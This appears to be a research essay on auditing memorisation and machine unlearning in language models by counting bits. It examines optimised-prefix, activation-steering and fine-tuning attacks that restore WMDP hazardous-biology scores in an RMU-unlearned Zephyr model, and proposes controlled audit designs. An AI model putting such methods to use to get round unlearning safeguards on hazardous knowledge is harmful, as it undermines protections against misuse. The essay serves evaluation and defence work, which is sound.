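Counting bits can help here because it requires only a cautious estimate of how predictable such prose can be. Suppose a 10-token prompt, which can carry 150 bits, makes a model reproduce 300 tokens of a Holmes story. A model that had not memorised the story could do this only if the text needed an average of no more than 0.5 bits per token. The most predictable 50-token windows in the four later books needed at least 70 bits, or 1.4 bits per token. Even if the whole Holmes passage were that predictable, it would contain 420 bits, which is 270 more than the prompt can carry.

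That margin leaves room for a fair amount of error in the estimate. Under the same assumptions, a 50-token passage gives a deficit of 80 bits, so the auditor would need a control.

A random canary needs no control texts because the auditor knows the probability of drawing it. Extracting the 12-digit canary with a single token gave a surplus of 24.9 bits. A rank test would need more than 30 million control texts to provide as much evidence.

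### Can models complete text they never saw?

Some researchers argue that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation. Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues take this position in a 2025 paper titled *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on*. Morris and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from an experiment in which they controlled all the training data.

Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token sequences of web text, after an extra step to remove duplicates. They then gave the models the openings of training sequences and of 10,000 unseen ones. With a very small training set, the models completed every training sequence from a 32-token opening. As the training set grew, the share of training sequences they completed fell, but it levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the share for unseen sequences. The researchers conclude that once a deduplicated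 dataset is large enough, generalisation accounts for all successful extraction.

Cooper and colleagues object that neither group removed near-duplicates of training text from the sequences it treated as unseen. A model trained on a sentence with one comma moved has effectively been trained on the original. Liu and colleagues' examples included famous passages, such as quotations from the US Constitution, which a model may well have memorised from other copies. Cooper and colleagues also argue that failure with one extraction procedure has no bearing on claims based on another.

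The objection explains well why models complete some supposedly unseen text, and the contaminated Wikipedia controls show how easily this happens. But Morris and colleagues' result is still not evidence of memorisation. A matched comparison doesn't support a claim of memorisation either when training and unseen sequences have the same success rate.

The two sides mostly studied different kinds of text. Deduplication removes the repeated copies that a model is most likely to memorise, whereas a bestseller such as *The Da Vinci Code* probably appears online in many copies and quotations. Length also matters, since OLMo 2 completed some unseen 10-token endings, but its only success at 50 tokens was on a contaminated control.

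Definitions of unseen text also differ. When the question is whether a model contains a copyrighted passage, a near-duplicate in the training data counts the same as the original. But a near-duplicate from another source doesn't show that the developer used a particular file.

Repeating Morris and colleagues' experiment without near-duplicates among the unseen sequences would help show whether some of the extraction they attributed to generalisation was memorisation. That would be the case if the models then completed far fewer unseen sequences but just as many training sequences.

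## An unlearning audit worked through in bits

In 2024, researchers put an optimised prefix in front of every question in WMDP-Bio, and an unlearned model's score rose from 29.9% to 53.9%. They concluded that unlearning had hidden the model's knowledge of hazardous biology instead of removing it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still uses this kind of attack and interprets success in the same way. The 2024 researchers were probably right about their model, but the prefix is weak evidence for their conclusion, and a different experiment in their paper supports it much better.

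### The score in bits

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked a version of the chat model Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU, the method that disrupts activations on unwanted text. They optimised a single prefix of at least 100 tokens, using six of the test's 1,273 four-option questions. As the model's answer, they took whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability. The multiple-choice formula converts the scores into information about the answer key:

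| Model | Accuracy | Bits about the answer key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr before unlearning | 64.4% | 632 |
| After RMU | 29.9% | 11 |
| After RMU, with the prefix | 53.9% | 348 |

The prefix brought back 70% of the lost accuracy, but only 54% of the lost information.

Feng and colleagues estimate that the correct answers take 1,430 bits, which would barely fit into the roughly 1,500 bits that a 100-token prefix can carry. Without the credit for lucky guesses, reaching the score takes only 348 bits, or about 380 using their rounded figures, so the prefix could carry about four times as much information as necessary.

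The attack probably could not have used all 1,500 bits of the prefix. Fort's attacks on activations needed 16 to 25 bits of control for each bit of output, and at that rate a 100-token prefix would deliver only 60 to 94 bits of answers. But a better optimiser might deliver more, so the auditor still has to use all 1,500 bits as the limit.

### Scoring well without the biology

A prefix can also raise the score without containing any answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP-Bio. A prefix that made the model prefer long options would need very little information and could account for 16 of the 24 points the model gained.

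They also showed three larger models the four options without the question, and the models scored 50.1%, 51.4% and 54.7%. Some of this may come from real knowledge of biology, which can help a model recognise a false statement among the options. Even so, a model can score 53.9% without reading the questions.

Sondej and Yang noticed a similar pattern on WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity test. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which their attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven. With so few questions, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 11, so this is only a hint.

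An accuracy of 53.9% is worth about 159 bits instead of 348 when the reference always picks the longest option. O'Brien and colleagues found 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone. Scoring the prefix separately on these and on the other 868 would show how much of its gain depends on shortcuts.

### What the optimiser could see

The answers to the six training questions contain 12 bits. Łucki and colleagues chose questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model incorrectly, and this choice depends on the answer key. There are about $2^{52}$ ways to choose six questions from 1,273, so the choice could add as many as 52 more bits.

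If these 64 bits had been the optimiser's only information about the answers, the attack would have been convincing, with a surplus of 284 bits over a blind guesser and 95 over the longest-option rule.

However, the optimiser also used the original Zephyr. For each training question, it took the first ten tokens of Zephyr's response as the target and compared the two models' activations at three layers, over the question and 35 tokens of response. The last 25 tokens alone involved more than 300,000 numbers per question.

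These activations are more likely to give the optimiser information about how a biology question is normally processed than about the other 1,267 answers. That would favour the explanation that the prefix reactivated knowledge. But nobody measured how much information came through this route, so the source limit is unknown.

Without the original model, the attack might be too weak, since ordinary GCG had already failed against RMU. Łucki and colleagues mention a substitute, the unlearned model after fine-tuning has undone the unlearning. If the fine-tuning texts contain nothing about the tested answers, any knowledge of them in the substitute must have come from the unlearned model.

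### A prefix tuned on an overfitted model

For direct evidence of injection, Feng and colleagues tuned a prefix on a Llama model overfitted to the test. This prefix raised the untouched model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, a gain of about 248 bits. But they report no control prefix tuned on an ordinary copy, so the experiment does not show that any of those bits came from the answer key.

A second control would be a copy of the model overfitted to a shuffled answer key. If the prefix transmits answers, a prefix tuned on this copy should push the untouched model towards the shuffled answers. If it mostly improves test-taking, the untouched model's score against the real key should still rise.

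O'Brien and colleagues come closer to a demonstration. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents on hazardous biology, then optimised changes to the models' activations on 32 held-out questions. The changes were surprisingly effective at raising the multiple-choice scores of models that had hardly seen the subject, but they did not work when the researchers hid the options and compared the probabilities of the four answer texts. The researchers suspect that the models learned general rules for picking options.

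Changing activations directly is a more powerful attack than adding a prefix. The same filtered models largely resisted optimised hard prompts, so Łucki and colleagues' prefix is less likely to have supplied Zephyr's answers.

### Letters and written answers

Feng and colleagues also scored the attack on the unlearned Zephyr by judging the text of the answers. Accuracy was then only 26.3%, compared with 53.9% by answer letter.

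Feng and colleagues describe the second test as open-ended generation, but the caption of their graph suggests a choice among the four answer texts. If it was a choice, 26.3% is about what a blind guesser gets and is worth less than one bit, but it would be far above chance if the model had to write each answer unaided. Either way, they report that the prefix improved the result little.

This counts against the idea that the prefix simply restored the model's knowledge of biology, because that should have helped with both tests. A prefix that conveyed answer letters or a rule for comparing options would produce the pattern they found, and a prefix that only partly repaired the model might too. Łucki and colleagues found that some prefixes got the model to converse normally about WMDP questions, but its responses were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the best scores did not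 always restore conversation.

Feng and colleagues conclude from their experiments that an evaluation should inject as little information as possible and test the model in the ways people will use it. They recommend that auditors report results in several formats and disclose an injection budget, a fixed amount of information the attack may supply.

The budget is useful only in comparison with the target. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues searched for a separate suffix of up to five tokens for each question that would make the model choose the right letter. Five tokens can carry 75 bits, and the letter contains 2, so success on this test is no evidence that the model knows the answer. For written answers they allowed 20 tokens, or 299 bits, also far more than a short answer contains.

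The ratios can still be useful for comparing models. The median compression ratio for written biology answers fell from 2.5 to 1.25 after RMU, while the ratio for chemistry, which RMU did not target, stayed at 1.67. RMU evidently made the biology answers harder to elicit, though the ratios do not measure how much knowledge remained.

### Redesigning the audit

The simplest repair is a shorter prefix. At the rounded figure of 380 bits, a cap of 24 tokens (359 bits) leaves a margin of about 20 bits. With the exact figures, and with better references than a blind guesser, the cap has to be lower:

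| Reference | Its accuracy | Bits needed to reach 53.9% | Longest prefix (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind guesser | 25% | 348 | 21 |
| Model trained without the subject | 40% | 250 | 15 |
| Always the longest option | 46% | 159 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, shown only the options | 55% | 0 | none |

These figures assume that each reference is equally unsure about every question.

Such short prefixes may not work. Łucki and colleagues set a minimum of 100 tokens because earlier research had found that long prefixes succeed more often. Removing the shortcut questions lowers the cap further. On the remaining 868 questions, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scores 43.2% and their most strictly filtered model scores 34.7%. The difference amounts to 69 bits, so even an attack that recovered all of it could use no more than three tokens.

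A practical audit therefore has to close the source and use a control, and can then allow a longer prefix. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, which makes the following design possible:

1. Take the unfiltered model and a filtered one, and put both through the same unlearning. An attack can then repair the same kind of damage in each.
2. Fix the questions in advance. From the 868 without known shortcuts, draw 68 at random for optimisation and keep 800 for scoring, with questions from the same paper on the same side.
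3. Give the optimiser the answers to the 68 questions and no access to a model that still has the knowledge.
4. Run the same search on both models, with the same prefix length, number of steps and number of restarts. Choose the final prefix by its score on the 68 questions.
5. Score the 800 questions by letter and by answer text, and test general knowledge before and after unlearning.

With 800 questions, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 34.7% and 43.2% about once in 4,000 audits, which is 12 bits of evidence. If the attack recovers only part of the knowledge, the evidence will be weaker, and the auditor may need more questions.

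### What a retrained reference costs and catches

The filtered model in this design is a retrained reference, a model trained the same way but without the data that unlearning was supposed to remove. One run took O'Brien and colleagues about 15,600 processor-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. A $476,000 computing contract covered all their pretraining runs. Outsiders cannot make such a reference for Zephyr because Mistral has not published the training data for Zephyr's base model.

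The control is practical with smaller models and invented facts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) built references for 45 cases, using nine models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with five random seeds each. In each case, Yang and Yeung trained a model on four facts to forget and four to keep, and trained the reference the same way but without the four facts to forget. They then compared 820 unlearned models with these references.

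Researchers often judge unlearning by how closely a model matches the reference on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung took models that passed this check and tested them on new phrasings. The supposedly forgotten facts had on average 4.1 bits less surprisal than if the models had never learned them, so the models still held information that the check had missed.

Comparison with the references also showed that Yang and Yeung's pass marks were badly set. They had fixed limits on damage to the facts a model should keep and on how well it recovered after relearning the others. The reference, a correctly retrained model, met all their criteria in only one of 45 cases, so failing them cannot show that unlearning failed. In 41 cases, even the model before unlearning failed the mark for facts it should keep.

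On TOFU, the official retrained model gave the forgotten answers a surprisal of 0.7 to 2.9 bits, compared with about 11.5 bits for new questions of a similar kind. This model was never trained on the forgotten authors, so it must have predicted much of the text of the answers from their style. An auditor who used only the new questions as a baseline would have concluded that all 16 unlearned models had kept the facts.

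The same training could have produced many different references. When Yang and Yeung repeated the training, the surprisal of 90% of individual facts shifted by no more than 1.2 to 4.2 bits, depending on the model family. A difference smaller than this between an unlearned model and its reference is not evidence of a remnant.

Questions about facts that no model has learned are a much easier control to run, but too few of them can make a test useless. Yang and Yeung's test ranks the forgotten facts among never-learned ones. With four of each, there are only 70 possible arrangements, so the test can provide at most 6.1 bits of evidence. Checking 20 unlearned models at a 5% error rate requires 8.6 bits, so the test could not reject any of the 820. Raising the number of never-learned facts to 16 increases the maximum to 12.2 bits, and the test then rejected 498.

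The comparison is unreliable if the auditor only reads the models' outputs. Yang and Yeung built a fake unlearned model by subtracting a fixed amount from the scores of tokens in the forgotten answers, which left the knowledge intact. In 12 of the 45 cases, it passed every check that did not involve further training. They expect relearning to expose the fake at once. An auditor should therefore run the same attack on the unlearned model and the reference.

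*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a comparison. Its model keeps what it learned from the Harry Potter books in a component that the developer can switch off. With the component off, optimised prompts achieved about the same compression ratios as on a model retrained without the books, and fine-tuning restored the text at about the same rate. The attacks therefore gave no sign that the model still held information from the books.

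### Reporting the result

The best evidence about the unlearned Zephyr comes from fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues trained it on ten texts from general biology papers, chosen to exclude the hazardous subjects, and its score rose to 61.6%. Feng and colleagues cite 62.4% after five such texts, but those texts were about the hazardous subjects. The ten texts could carry far more bits than the answers contain, but they were mostly unrelated to the questions, and the training did not use the original model.

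O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models provide only an approximate control, because they differ from Zephyr and nobody trained them on the same ten texts. Fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text did not improve their scores, and even training on 305 million tokens of papers about the hazardous subjects had a limited effect. Ten general texts can therefore hardly have taught Zephyr the answers.

An audit report should contain at least the following entries, filled in here for both attacks:

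| Entry | Optimised prefix | Fine-tuning on ten texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection budget | At least 1,497 bits | About 30,000 bits, at 3 bits per token |
| Source | Six test questions and the original model | General biology papers |
| Recovered, against a blind guesser | 348 bits | 548 bits |
| Recovered, against the longest-option rule | 159 bits | 359 bits |
| Controls | No matched control | Similar models trained without the subject |
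| Verdict | Inconclusive | The model probably kept the knowledge |

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) offers some general support for treating a successful attack as evidence that information remains in the model. Across models, attack success correlated at 0.45 to 0.71 with a measure of the information left in their activations. A correlation of that size cannot show where the answers came from in a particular attack.

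An unsuccessful attack also needs a control. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Versions unlearned with RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 points, respectively. Others regained little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged their general abilities.

The following table assumes that the auditor fixed the questions and the attack in advance:

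| Result | What the auditor may claim |
| --- | --- |
| Recovered bits exceed the injection budget by 20 or more, against a capable reference | The unlearned model held information about the answers |
| No surplus, but the source was closed and the unlearned model clearly beats the retrained reference under the same attack | The unlearned model kept information that the reference lacks |
| No surplus, an open source and no control | Nothing about where the answers came from |
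| The attack works equally well on the retrained reference | The attack or general ability can explain the score, so it is no evidence of a remnant |
| The score rises by letter but not by answer text | The model chooses options better, but may not be able to state the facts |
| The attack fails and general knowledge is intact | This attack found no remnant, though another might |
| The attack fails and general knowledge has collapsed | The model is too damaged to show whether the knowledge is gone |
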